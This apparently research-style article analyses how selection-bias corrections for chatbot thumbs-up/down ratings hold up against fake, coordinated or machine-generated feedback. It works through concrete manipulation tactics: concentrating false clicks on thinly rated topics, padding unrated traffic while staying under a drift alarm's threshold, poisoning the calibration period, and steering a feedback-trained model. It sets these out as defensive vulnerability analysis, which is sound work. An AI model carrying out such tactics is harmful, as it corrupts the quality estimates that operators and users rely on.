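# Can Bias-Corrected Quality Estimates Survive Fake and Machine-Generated Ratings?

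## How user ratings become a quality estimate, and who might falsify them

Online services often ask users for ratings, such as stars for a hotel or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a chatbot's answer. Analysts turn these ratings into a quality estimate, a number for how good the product or system is on average. Few users leave ratings, and those who do are unrepresentative, so a plain average can be badly wrong. Statisticians have methods to correct for this, but most assume that every rating reports someone's actual experience. It is much less clear what happens to the corrected estimate when some ratings do not.

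Suppose an operator's chatbot gave 10,000 answers last week, and users clicked thumbs-up on 500 of them and thumbs-down on 1,000. These proportions, 5% and 10%, come from a worked example in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). A third of the ratings are positive, so the naive estimate is that 33% of the answers were good. But the response rate, the share of interactions that receive a rating, is only 15%, and the operator has no direct knowledge of how good the other 8,500 answers were.

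Fifteen percent is also generous. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. In about 36,000 turns of conversation, they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down roughly 200 times, or on 0.6% of turns.

### Why the raters are not typical

Selection bias is the error that arises because people who leave ratings differ from those who do not. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tend to rate very good or very bad experiences but not middling ones, and that a "silent majority" never rates at all. In 2010, Scientific American's *Manipulation of the Crowd* described products that had many one-star and five-star reviews online. When researchers surveyed people offline about some of the same products, most opinions were around three or four stars, with almost no ones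 or fives.

Chatbot feedback seems to lean towards complaint. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of user messages, and suggests this is because satisfied users often just end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) similarly finds that later messages in two public collections of chat logs often contain negative feedback and seldom praise. Both papers count written remarks, not clicks, so they are only indirect evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nam and colleagues suggest that users often have to complain or clarify to get a better answer, while praise gets them nothing, and this motive probably applies to those ratings too.

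The resulting error can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system with a naive figure of 34% and a corrected one of 83%.

### Three kinds of missing rating

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds with confusing names, so a numerical example helps. Suppose the operator splits last week's answers by topic.

| Topic | Answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Response rate | Positive share of ratings |
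| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 4,000 | 240 | 960 | 30% | 20% |
| Writing | 6,000 | 260 | 40 | 5% | 87% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 15% | 33% |

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if every answer had the same chance of getting one. The 1,500 rated answers would then be a fair sample, and 33% would be right apart from sampling error. But the table shows that coding answers received ratings six times as often as writing answers, so the ratings are not missing completely at random.

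*Missing at random* is a weaker condition than missing completely at random. The missing ratings may differ systematically from the ones the operator has, as long as recorded information explains the whole difference. Here that information would be the topic. Coders rate often and writers rarely, but within each topic a good answer is as likely to be rated as a bad one. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses blood pressure as its example. Doctors measure it more often in older patients and in patients with cardiovascular disease, whose readings tend to be higher, so the recorded readings are higher on average than the readings of all patients would be. Yet among patients of the same age and cardiovascular health, the unrecorded readings may well be similar to the recorded ones.

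Ratings are *missing not at random* when the chance of a rating depends on what the rating would have been, even within a group. For example, a developer clicks thumbs-down when the code fails but leaves no rating when it runs. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's medical example, a doctor who can see that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh that patient and record the result.

Suppose satisfied coders click 12% of the time and dissatisfied coders 48%. The 240 thumbs-up would then represent 2,000 good answers (240 divided by 0.12), and the 960 thumbs-down would represent 2,000 bad ones. Half of the coding answers would be good, compared with a fifth if we used the ratings alone, even though the numbers in the table are the same.

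The operator cannot tell from the recorded data whether ratings are "missing at random." Bhaskaran and Smeeth call this assumption untestable, because testing it would require the values that nobody recorded. An analyst who rejects the assumption needs an explicit model of why values go missing, built case by case, according to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*.

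### Two basic corrections

A correction, in the sense used here, is a statistical method that adjusts a quality estimate for selection bias. The simplest is post-stratification: estimate quality within groups, then average the groups by their true share of use. In the table, coding supplies 80% of the ratings (1,200 of 1,500) but only 40% of the answers, which is why the naive figure is so low. Post-stratification gives coding a weight of 0.4 and writing a weight of 0.6:

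0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 86.7% = 8% + 52% = 60%

Inverse-probability weighting gives each rating a weight of one divided by the chance that it would be left. A coding answer had a 30% chance of getting a rating, so each coding rating counts as 1/0.30, or about 3.3 answers. A writing answer had a 5% chance, so each writing rating counts as 20 answers. The 240 coding thumbs-up therefore represent 800 good answers, and the 260 writing thumbs-up represent 5,200. The total is 6,000 good answers out of 10,000, which is again 60%.

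The two methods agree because, when the analyst works out the chance of a rating from the same topic counts, they are the same calculation done in a different order. They differ when that chance depends on many things at once, such as the length of the conversation, the hour and the user's habits. Groups split on all of these would soon be nearly empty, so analysts fit a model that predicts the chance for each interaction and weight each rating by the inverse of that chance. The drawback is that a rating with a very small predicted chance gets a very large weight.

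Both corrections, in this basic form, rely on ratings being missing at random given the topic. If coders click at the uneven rates above, the true figure is 72% (2,000 good coding answers plus 5,200 good writing answers), and both methods still return 60%. That is much closer than 33%, but the operator can't tell from the calculation that it is 12 points too low. To get 72%, the operator would need the 12% and 48% click rates, which the dashboard doesn't contain.

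### Uneven response, careless clicks and manipulation

So far, every rating has been honest. Now suppose that coders are equally likely to rate an answer whether or not they like it, and that a rival company's accounts gave 720 of the 960 thumbs-down on coding answers. The honest coding ratings are then 240 up and 240 down, so half of the coding answers were good. That is the same share as in the case where coders rated more often when displeased, and the table of ratings is also identical.

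The 720 clicks could also be careless spam. Perhaps the operator paid some testers to try the product, and they pressed the same button under every answer to finish sooner. Their clicks don't reflect their experience, but nobody is trying to shift the estimate. Careless clicks can bias the estimate even when they are random. If 80% of answers are good and a tenth of the ratings are coin flips, the estimate falls to 77%.

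A false rating is one that someone casts to move the estimate rather than to report an experience. Manipulation is the use of false ratings or selectively chosen interactions to move the estimate.

The cause of the extra thumbs-down matters because the remedies differ. An operator who mistakes the rival's clicks for honest complaints might decide that unhappy coders click four times as readily as happy ones, and count each coding thumbs-down as a quarter. This gives the right answer for the week, since 960 thumbs-down become 240 and the coding figure is 50%. Honest users would not double their complaints about an unchanged chatbot, but the rival can send 1,440 false clicks next week instead of 720. The quarter-weight then leaves 420 thumbs-down against 240 thumbs-up, and the coding figure falls to 36%. Conversely, an operator who deletes 720 honest complaints as fraud loses 720 reports of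 code that did not work.

Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, formalizes this resemblance by modeling each review as the seller's true reputation plus an error. Sterner classifies biases by whether they shift the error's average, widen its spread, or correlate the errors of different reviews. Fake reviews and selection bias both shift the average. Collecting more reviews narrows the spread of an average but does not correct either shift. Reducing one bias can also worsen the other. Strict checks on who may post a review keep out fakes but also deter some honest reviewers, and those who remain may be even less typical than before.

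### Who gains, and by what means

Sellers have the most obvious motive to falsify ratings. Sterner surveys many studies in which better and more numerous reviews lead to higher sales, better placement in search results and buyers who will pay more. Some sellers buy positive reviews on dedicated markets. Sellers can also profit from fake negative reviews of their rivals, but these appear to be less common, perhaps because sellers see them as riskier and harder to arrange. Buyers occasionally manipulate ratings too, as when hotel guests threaten to post an unfair review unless they get compensation.

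Model developers are also sellers, and a high place on a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes is free advertising. A developer could also want a competitor's model to fall in the rankings. A political group might try to make a chatbot's answers on a contested subject look unpopular, hoping the operator will change them. It might also try to vote down an unwelcome correction on Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes.

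Any of these parties can start by clicking dishonestly from an ordinary account. One account has little effect, and platforms can cap its contribution, so the next step is to run many accounts that each pose as a separate person. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts. Manipulation is coordinated when many accounts follow one plan, whether one person runs them all or many people have agreed to help.

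A manipulator can also distort the estimate more subtly, without any false ratings, by choosing what to ask. A rival who knows that a chatbot is bad at some type of puzzle can ask it only those puzzles and click thumbs-down after each failure. Every click is accurate, but the estimate falls because the questions do not resemble what real users ask. The rival's conversations also add to the traffic on that topic, which raises the weight that post-stratification gives it. If a company trains its model on the feedback, the manipulation can also change the model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in experiments that one ordinary user's choice of prompts and ratings can change a model's answers for everyone.

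The newest way to fake ratings is to use a language model. Machine-generated feedback consists of ratings, reviews or survey answers that a language model produces and somebody presents as human. Clicks were already easy to fake, but language models also make it easy to fake what surrounds them, including varied and plausible comments, consistent survey answers and an ordinary-looking conversation beforehand. Sterner argues that generative AI lowers the cost of faking reviews more than the cost of catching them, so manipulation will grow unless detection improves as fast. Sterner deduces this from a framework and does not measure it.

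Correcting for selection bias could make manipulation harder, easier, or neither. Post-stratification weights each topic by its share of use, so a flood of false thumbs-down on coding questions can ruin the coding estimate but affects only 40% of the overall estimate, unless the flood also inflates coding's measured traffic. But each writing rating stands for 20 answers and each coding rating for only 3.3, so a manipulator with few clicks would have more effect by rating writing answers. If false ratings are spread across topics in the same proportions as honest ones, they make up the same fraction of every topic's ratings, and the correction neither dampens nor amplifies their effect. Which of these is closest to what happens in practice?

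## The correction for thumbs-up data and its assumption of honest feedback

The answer depends on which correction the operator uses. The most fully developed one for thumbs data comes from Morandi and Viswanathan, two Cisco researchers who published it in May 2026. It first post-stratifies by topic, as in the coding and writing example. It then tries to estimate how much more readily dissatisfied users click, which post-stratification ignores.

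### From conversations to a quality estimate

Real chat logs have no topic labels such as "coding" or "writing", so the method has to find the topics. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The UMAP algorithm compresses each list to a few numbers, and the HDBSCAN algorithm then finds dense clusters of prompts. It treats each cluster as a topic and labels prompts outside every cluster "noise".

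For each topic, the operator then needs only the number of interactions (n), the number of ratings (m) and the number of thumbs-up (y). In the earlier table, coding has n = 4,000, m = 1,200 and y = 240.

The simplest version of the model, called Basic, estimates each topic's response rate (roughly m/n) and its positive share (roughly y/m), and takes the positive share as the topic's quality. The estimates differ somewhat from these ratios because the model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates all the topics together and pulls those with few ratings towards the average of the rest. A topic with three ratings, all thumbs-down, therefore doesn't get a quality of zero. The model is also Bayesian, so every estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

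The overall quality estimate Q is then the post-stratified average of the topic qualities q, where N is the total number of interactions:

Q = sum over topics of (n / N) × q

Apart from the pull towards the average, this is the calculation that gave 60% in the coding and writing example. It needs the same assumption, that ratings are missing at random within each topic.

### Two equations and three unknowns

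To drop that assumption, we can give the two kinds of user separate response rates. Satisfied users rate at rate r₊ and dissatisfied users at rate r₋. The expected counts in a topic are then:

m = n × [q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋]

y = n × q × r₊

(The authors write the second equation as a share of m, which comes to the same thing.) The operator knows n, m and y, and wants q. But r₊ and r₋ are unknown too, so there are two equations in three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations solve them. Here are four for the coding topic:

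| Quality q | Satisfied users who rate (r₊) | Dissatisfied users who rate (r₋) | Ratio r₋ / r₊ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 38% | 16% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 12% | 48% | 4 |
| 70% | 9% | 80% | 9.3 |

Every row produces 240 thumbs-up and 960 thumbs-down from 4,000 answers. More traffic wouldn't help distinguish them, since ten times as many interactions would multiply the counts in all four rows by ten. Basic picks the top row by assuming the two response rates are equal.

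Dividing thumbs-up by thumbs-down gives a more convenient form:

q / (1 − q) = (r₋ / r₊) × y / (m − y)

The odds that an answer was good equal the odds of a thumbs-up multiplied by the complaint ratio, r₋ / r₊. An operator who knew that ratio would need only the ratings to calculate the odds that an answer was good.

### Adding knowledge of the feedback channel

Morandi and Viswanathan solve this by supplying rough values for the two response rates from outside the data. In their preferred model, Hierarchical-Informed, satisfied users rate about 7% of the time, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 4% to 11%. Dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a range of 1.4 to 4.6. These are Bayesian priors, starting beliefs that the data can shift. They rejected a prior on quality because it would encode the answer they were trying to estimate.

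The coding topic shows how the priors work. If exactly 7% of satisfied users clicked, the 240 thumbs-up would stand for 3,429 good answers, and quality would be 86%. If the complaint ratio were exactly 2.5, quality would be 38%. These estimates conflict, so the model weights the two priors by their strength. A rough calculation for this topic alone puts the most plausible quality at about 49%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends heavily on the priors.

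The operator sets the priors from a dashboard, which shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down as shares of all answers, say 5% and 10%, not as shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users. To convert one into the other, the operator must guess the average quality. The paper suggests assuming 50%, which gives a response rate of 10% for satisfied users and a complaint ratio of 2. It argues that this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to absorb the error for any true quality between 30% and 70%, a range it considers generous for a commercial product.

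I don't think this defence works. The 83% they cite for a deployed system is outside that range. That figure comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), an earlier public disclosure of the method. The arithmetic is also circular. If an operator derives the two rates by assuming that half the answers are good, and then applies the correction to the same counts, the result is 50%. The estimate moves away from 50% only because topics differ from one another or because later data differ from the calibration data.

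Real feedback channels also vary more than the default values allow. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, includes monthly figures for 563,612 rated interactions, of which 79.8% were thumbs-up, so not every thumbs channel leans towards complaint. If we treat this traffic as one topic, equal response rates would imply a quality of 80%, and the default complaint ratio of 2.5 would imply 91%. The 50% shortcut would put quality at 50% and imply that satisfied users click four times as readily as dissatisfied ones. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these is right.

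### The test on UltraFeedback

To test the method, the authors needed data in which the quality of every answer was known. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four model-written answers to each prompt, each scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4. They sampled 5,000 prompts, which gave 20,000 interactions, and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7. By that standard, 62.5% were good. GPT-4's scores have their own biases, such as a preference for certain lengths, and the authors say they are testing whether the method recovers the GPT-4 figure, not human opinion.

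HDBSCAN found 18 topics covering 10,232 interactions, and the paper drops the other 9,768 as noise. It argues that a thin, scattered group can't support its own estimate, but an operator who did the same would have quality estimates for only about half the traffic.

They then hid the labels and simulated users. Each topic got a random base response rate between 2% and 12%, and a random multiplier between 1 and 10 for bad answers. About 16.7% of interactions received a rating.

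| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive average | 26% | – | 36 |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | – | 25 |
| Basic | 36% | 33% to 40% | 26 |
| One quality and one pair of response rates for everything | 37% | 19% to 59% | 25 |
| Quality by topic, one pair of response rates for all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% | 22 |
| Quality and response rates by topic, vague priors | 30% | 14% to 53% | 32 |
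| Quality and response rates by topic, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% | 8 |

The 85% result is the most instructive failure. Sharing one pair of response rates across topics leaves fewer unknowns than equations, so the model has a definite solution. But the simulated rates differed between topics, and fitting them with a single pair pushed the quality estimates up, producing a narrow interval that missed the true value. The model with vague priors differs from the informed one only in its priors about clicking, and its interval also missed the true value, despite being wide.

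An operator would not have noticed the error from how well each model fitted, either. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts data it has not seen, Basic did almost as well as the informed model, although its quality estimate was 26 points off. Both models reproduce the counts, but the counts don't determine the true quality.

The authors also varied the strength of the bias by changing the largest multiplier that a topic could get. These are the errors in percentage points:

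| Largest complaint multiplier | Naive | Inverse-probability weighting | Basic | Informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no complaint bias) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

(The abstract gives the naive error as 25 to 43 points across this range, which doesn't match the 2.5 in the paper's table.) The informed model is by far the best when complaints are over-represented and the worst when they aren't, because it then corrects for a bias that is absent. That seems an acceptable tradeoff if the operator is confident that the bias exists.

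The authors re-ran the simulation 50 times with the same answers but freshly drawn clicking behaviour. The informed model's 95% interval contained the true quality in all 50 runs, and Basic's in none. This is good evidence that the informed model doesn't understate its uncertainty, but its intervals were typically 40 points wide. An interval that wide would contain the true quality of 62.5% even if it were centred anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Basic's intervals were about 6 points wide and about 26 points off.

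I'd also discount the result somewhat because the priors suit the simulator. Its base response rates are drawn evenly between 2% and 12%, so they average 7%, which is the centre of the prior, and the authors say they calibrated that default for the simulator. The bias sweep changes the complaint multiplier but never the base rates, so it doesn't test what happens when the 7% is badly wrong. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues found, the 10,232 interactions would have produced about 61 ratings, or three or four per topic. The authors do tell operators to re-centre the priors for each product and check how far the estimate moves when the priors change.

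### Every simulated click was true

Users in the simulator differ in whether they rate an answer, but every rating follows the same rule. An answer gets a thumbs-up if GPT-4 scored it 7 or more and a thumbs-down otherwise. None of the users are careless testers or rivals giving false ratings, so the 50 out of 50 is a result about honest users who respond unevenly.

Morandi and Viswanathan list spam, coordinated review attacks and feedback that someone generates with a language model to defeat the correction among their limitations. They call robustness to such manipulation "an open problem".

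The equations show why it is a hard one. Suppose that a topic also receives f₊ false thumbs-up and f₋ false thumbs-down:

y = n × q × r₊ + f₊

m − y = n × (1 − q) × r₋ + f₋

Now there are two equations in five unknowns, even before counting fake conversations that inflate n. In principle the operator could add priors for f₊ and f₋ as well. But the authors expect their priors to carry over from one model version to the next because the priors describe how people use a particular pair of buttons, and honest people's habits are fairly stable, whereas an attacker's click count may not be. Without terms for false ratings, a burst of false thumbs-down will appear in the estimates as worse answers, users who are quicker to complain, or both.

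The method includes alarms for sudden change. One compares each topic's quality across two time windows and goes off when the evidence for a difference is strong, so a large attack on one topic might well trigger it. However, the method is designed to respond to drift by recalibrating on the new data, including any false clicks. The authors haven't measured how often the alarms catch real changes or give false alarms. They also recommend comparing the estimate with a small anchor set, a sample of interactions whose quality trusted judges have labelled. This is the only check here that doesn't depend on users' clicks.

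### Do other corrections assume honesty too?

Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, use no priors on typical behaviour. They assume only that, whatever score people have in mind, the chance that they post it is at least some known number. They then look for the method with the smallest worst-case error.

When the number of silent people is unknown, Guo and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest plausible averages and use the midpoint as their estimate. For the lowest average, they assume that people with high scores always post and people with low scores post only at the floor rate, so each low score posted represents many that were not. For the highest, they assume the reverse. They prove that with unlimited raters no method has a smaller worst-case error. When the number of silent people is known, they instead fill in the missing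 ratings with a blend of the lowest and highest possible scores.

They tested both methods on hotel data with 96,646 private survey ratings, which they treated as the truth, and 47,820 public reviews. On a seven-point scale, the true average was 5.53 and the plain average of the reviews was 5.75. The midpoint method gave 5.66, a modest improvement. The fill-in method gave 6.03, which is worse than no correction. They suspect that it guards against extreme patterns that real hotel ratings don't follow.

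For thumbs data, the worst-case approach would be safe but nearly useless. If we ignore the traffic count and set the floor at 5%, last week's 500 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down give a plausible range for quality of 2% to 91%, with a midpoint of 47%.

This method also assumes honest raters. Every rating in the model is either true or missing, and the paper explicitly excludes malicious behaviour. It notes that earlier defences against spammers rely on watching how each person rates many items, which is impossible with a single item. A false one-star review would therefore represent as many silent guests as a true one.

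Some work on recommender systems does allow for wrong ratings. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) treats mistaken ratings as measurement error and handles them together with ratings that are missing not at random. That suits slips and careless clicks, but it seems much less suited to manipulation, where somebody chooses which ratings to falsify and in which direction.

No 2026 study seems to have tested a correction for thumbs data on false ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) corrupts raters in a different kind of scoring system. The closest match is Kim's *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026), which concerns treatment effects, such as how much weight people gain after they quit smoking. Kim attacked a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of who gets the treatment with a model of outcomes and stays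 consistent if either model is right. For ratings, the first would be a model of who responds. The estimator uses inverse-probability weights, so an unusual record can have a large effect on the estimate.

In Kim's simulations, the attacker knew the whole analysis and added records to a dataset of 1,500. Each record had to look plausible, with a realistic profile and an outcome that wasn't extreme. The true effect was 0.5. Adding 1%, or 15 records, typically lowered the estimate by 0.113 when the treated and untreated groups both included every type of person. When some types were almost always or almost never treated, adding 15 records lowered it by 1.761, more than three times the true effect. Adding plausible records at random barely changed the estimate.

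Having one of the two models right gave no protection against this. In the intermediate case, the estimate moved by 0.413 with both models right, 0.578 with the outcome model wrong and 0.256 with the treatment model wrong. With 5% added, a mixture of different records moved the estimate by 0.507, while copies of the single most damaging record moved it by 0.247. I suspect this is because the analysis refits its models after the attack, and many copies of one rare record make that kind of record look less rare, which shrinks its weight.

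In thumbs data, a topic that hardly anyone rates is the equivalent of a rare treatment. But Kim's numbers don't transfer directly, because a thumb is either up or down, so a single click can't be as extreme as the outcomes in those simulations.

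## Calculating how far false ratings move a corrected estimate

Because a thumb is either up or down, the post-stratification formula gives the effect of a false click without simulation. The worked examples below are original calculations using invented counts, so they show what the formulas imply, not what any attacker has achieved.

### The leverage of one click

Take a topic that makes up a share w of all traffic and has m ratings, of which a fraction p are positive. One false thumbs-up raises the topic's positive share by (1 − p) / (m + 1). Post-stratification multiplies that by the topic's share of traffic. So the leverage of a false thumbs-up, meaning how far one added rating moves the estimate, is

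w × (1 − p) / (m + 1)

A false thumbs-down lowers the estimate by w × p / (m + 1). The naive average follows the same formulas with w = 1 and all the ratings counted together. If users like the topic about as much as the rest of the product, a click there moves the corrected estimate more than the naive one by a factor of roughly

overall response rate / topic's response rate

Suppose a chatbot has two topics with 5,000 interactions each. Users left 500 ratings in the first and only 25 in the second, and 60% were positive in both. The response rate is 5.25% overall and 0.5% in the second topic, so the factor is about 10. The first false thumbs-up in the second topic moves the corrected estimate by 0.77 percentage points and the naive average by 0.08.

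| False thumbs-up in the thin topic | Naive average | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 62% | 70% |
| 100 | 66% | 76% |
| 475 | 79% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 80% |

Twenty-five clicks, under 5% of all ratings, are enough to add ten points. Adding ten points through the busy topic would take 500 clicks.

The correction does help against a large flood. However many false thumbs-up arrive, the thin topic can't score above 100%, so the estimate can't rise by more than w × (1 − p), or 20 points. Past 475 clicks the corrected estimate is the safer of the two. (The table holds traffic shares fixed. If each of 1,000 false clicks came with its own new conversation, the corrected estimate would reach 81%.)

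The uncertainty interval does not reveal the attack. The standard 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 50% to 70% before the attack and from about 64% to 76% after 25 false thumbs-up. It narrows because the thin topic now has twice as many ratings and they agree more, and it no longer contains 60%.

How far a false rating moves the estimate depends on both the response rate and the ratings already there. In the earlier coding and writing example, users rated writing a sixth as often as coding. A false thumbs-down moves the estimate 26 times as far in writing as in coding. But a false thumbs-up moves it by the same 0.027 points in both, because 87% of writing ratings were already positive, which left little room for improvement.

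Pollsters have met this problem with an honest respondent. The USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times poll of the 2016 American presidential election included a 19-year-old black man from Illinois who supported Donald Trump. Because the sample had few young black men, the pollsters gave him a large weight, in some polls 30 times the average. Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016) quotes the New York Times as finding that he could improve Trump's national margin by a point, although he was one of around 3,000 panelists. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC center behind the poll, replied that removing him would move the popular-vote estimate by less than one percent, and that the confidence intervals widened whenever he took part. One heavily weighted person does widen the interval, but 25 accounts that all agree can narrow it.

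People who falsify answers for money may also claim to belong to such groups. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of an online survey of 11,114 American adults, found that 18% answered yes to at least one impossible question, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. Respondents who claimed to be Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail this check than non-Hispanic white respondents, and many of them probably weren't Hispanic. Pew suggests that bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers especially want to recruit those groups. If so, the shortage of respondents that gives a group's answers extra weight also attracts false answers. Nobody in that survey was trying to move an estimate, but someone who was could choose the group deliberately.

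### What shrinkage absorbs

Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, argued that the poll's real mistake was its method. "Mister P" is multilevel regression and post-stratification, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the rest, as Morandi and Viswanathan's Basic model does. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) recommends it particularly for online samples, where many groups have very few observations.

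Suppose the model treats each topic as if it had 20 extra ratings, 60% of them positive. (The starting assumptions in Morandi and Viswanathan's Basic model are worth about 16 ratings on average.) After the attack, the thin topic has 40 thumbs-up from 50 ratings, plus 12 from the imaginary 20:

52 / 70 = 74%, so the estimate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 74% = 67%

Shrinkage has removed about three of the ten points. It does much less against 100 false ratings, which would still take the estimate to 74% because they far outnumber the 20 imaginary ones. A full hierarchical model also estimates from the data how strongly to shrink, so an attack that makes one topic stand out weakens the shrinkage by making the topics look more varied. If the thin topic really had improved to 80%, shrinkage would lower its estimate in the same way.

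### Manipulating the traffic instead of the ratings

Post-stratification uses two inputs, the ratings and the topic shares. An attacker can leave the ratings alone and change the shares. Suppose two topics have 5,000 interactions each, with true qualities of 90% and 40%. The estimate is 65%. Now someone sends 5,000 more chats on the better topic and rates none of them:

(10,000 × 90% + 5,000 × 40%) / 15,000 = 73%

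Every rating is still honest, and the estimate for each topic is right. The naive average doesn't move, since it doesn't depend on traffic. In general, adding k chats on a topic of quality q moves an estimate Q, based on N interactions, by k / (N + k) × (q − Q). A rival could put the same 5,000 chats on the worse topic and lower the estimate to 57%.

This prevalence stuffing is inefficient because each chat moves the estimate by only about 0.0025 points. But it leaves no suspicious ratings, and scripts can easily send the chats. Attackers can also combine it with false clicks. In the earlier example, 25 false thumbs-up raised the thin topic to 80% and the estimate to 70%. Another 5,000 unrated chats on that topic would raise the estimate to 73%.

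Morandi and Viswanathan's system checks for shifts in traffic by comparing the topic shares in the current batch with those in a reference window. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, with a default alarm threshold of 0.05. Going from equal shares to two-thirds and one-third scores about 0.02, so the attack in the example wouldn't trigger the alarm. An attacker could triple the better topic's traffic in one step, taking the estimate to 77.5%, and remain just under the threshold.

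Withholding ratings can also distort an estimate. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* that an attacker who only chooses which true values go missing can badly damage a model fitted with common methods for handling missing data. They assume the attacker knows which model and method the analyst will use. They point out that signing data at the source gives limited protection because every remaining value is genuine. The nearest equivalent for ratings would be a company showing feedback buttons mainly after conversations that seem to have gone well.

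### False clicks in the informed model

The informed model multiplies the odds of a thumbs-up by the complaint ratio to get the odds that an answer was good. If the complaint ratio is fixed, doubling the number of thumbs-up doubles those odds. An extra click changes the estimate more when it is of the scarcer kind. In the coding topic, which had 240 thumbs-up and 960 thumbs-down, one false thumbs-up offsets four honest thumbs-down.

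In practice the model also estimates the complaint ratio, so part of an attack's effect goes into that estimate instead of the quality estimate. Suppose a rival adds 960 false thumbs-down to the coding topic, each in its own conversation. In a rough calculation for that topic alone, with the default priors, these ratings move the most plausible quality from 49% to 36% and the most plausible complaint ratio from 3.8 to 4.5.

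Checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the attack, because falsified counts, like honest ones, exactly fit many combinations of quality and response rates. The only limit is that neither response rate can exceed 100%. After the rival's attack, a model that assumes honest users fits the counts perfectly at any quality between 5% and 61%. A true quality of 70% would fall outside that range.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved a general version of this result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model in which values are missing not at random, there is a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data equally well. The two differ only in what they imply about the unobserved values. Although the theorem concerns missing data, it holds for any table of counts, including a falsified one. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026),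 in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, study a condition weaker than missing at random under which the standard methods remain valid. It doesn't help here, because it reduces to missing at random when each record is either complete or incomplete in just one way, as a thumbs rating is.

An unusual ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down would not reveal an attack either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a conversational model in production, reports that this ratio varied significantly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation.

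False ratings can also distort the priors. Morandi and Viswanathan advise operators to calibrate them once, on a representative period, and keep them unchanged across deployments. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, their shortcut of assuming 50% quality gives a complaint ratio of 2 and an estimate of 50% for weeks with similar rating rates.

But if false clicks doubled the thumbs-down during the calibration period, the dashboard would show 20% and the operator would set the complaint ratio to 4. When the false clicks stopped and thumbs-up and thumbs-down returned to 5% and 10%, the model would attribute the honest complaints to users who are unusually prone to complain. Even allowing for the width of the priors, the estimate would be about 64%. Someone who wants to inflate the score would therefore add false thumbs-down during calibration. A rival would add false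 thumbs-up, and doubling them would later pull the estimate down to about 30%. A single week of clicking could bias the estimate for as long as the operator keeps the priors.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows that attackers can steer Bayesian estimates without inventing data, by deleting some true observations and duplicating others. These attacks can corrupt one chosen conclusion while barely changing the rest. With thumbs data, an attacker might repeat genuine conversations or report honest accounts to get them removed.

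### Auditing an estimate for its worst case

The leverage formula covers one click at a time in a simple model. For more complicated estimators, Kim developed an audit that estimates how far the worst plausible set of added records could move the result. The audit measures vulnerability and can't detect actual tampering.

The analyst first lists records that would pass the usual checks. In the simulations, Kim created four candidates from each real person's profile, treated or untreated, each with an outcome unusually high or low for such a person. The analyst then limits how many records can come from each source. In a small example with two sites, the limits were one record per profile, two per contributor, three per site and five overall.

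Next, the analyst calculates how far each candidate would push the estimate in the chosen direction, sorts the candidates from largest push to smallest, and accepts each one unless it would break a limit. Greedy methods like this often miss the best combination, but Kim proves that here the first k accepted records are the most damaging set of k. The proof requires the fitted models to stay fixed and the limits to be nested, meaning that any two limited groups are either separate or one inside the other. Limits on a feedback channel might not be nested, because one account can rate answers in many topics, so a cap per account and a cap per topic would overlap.

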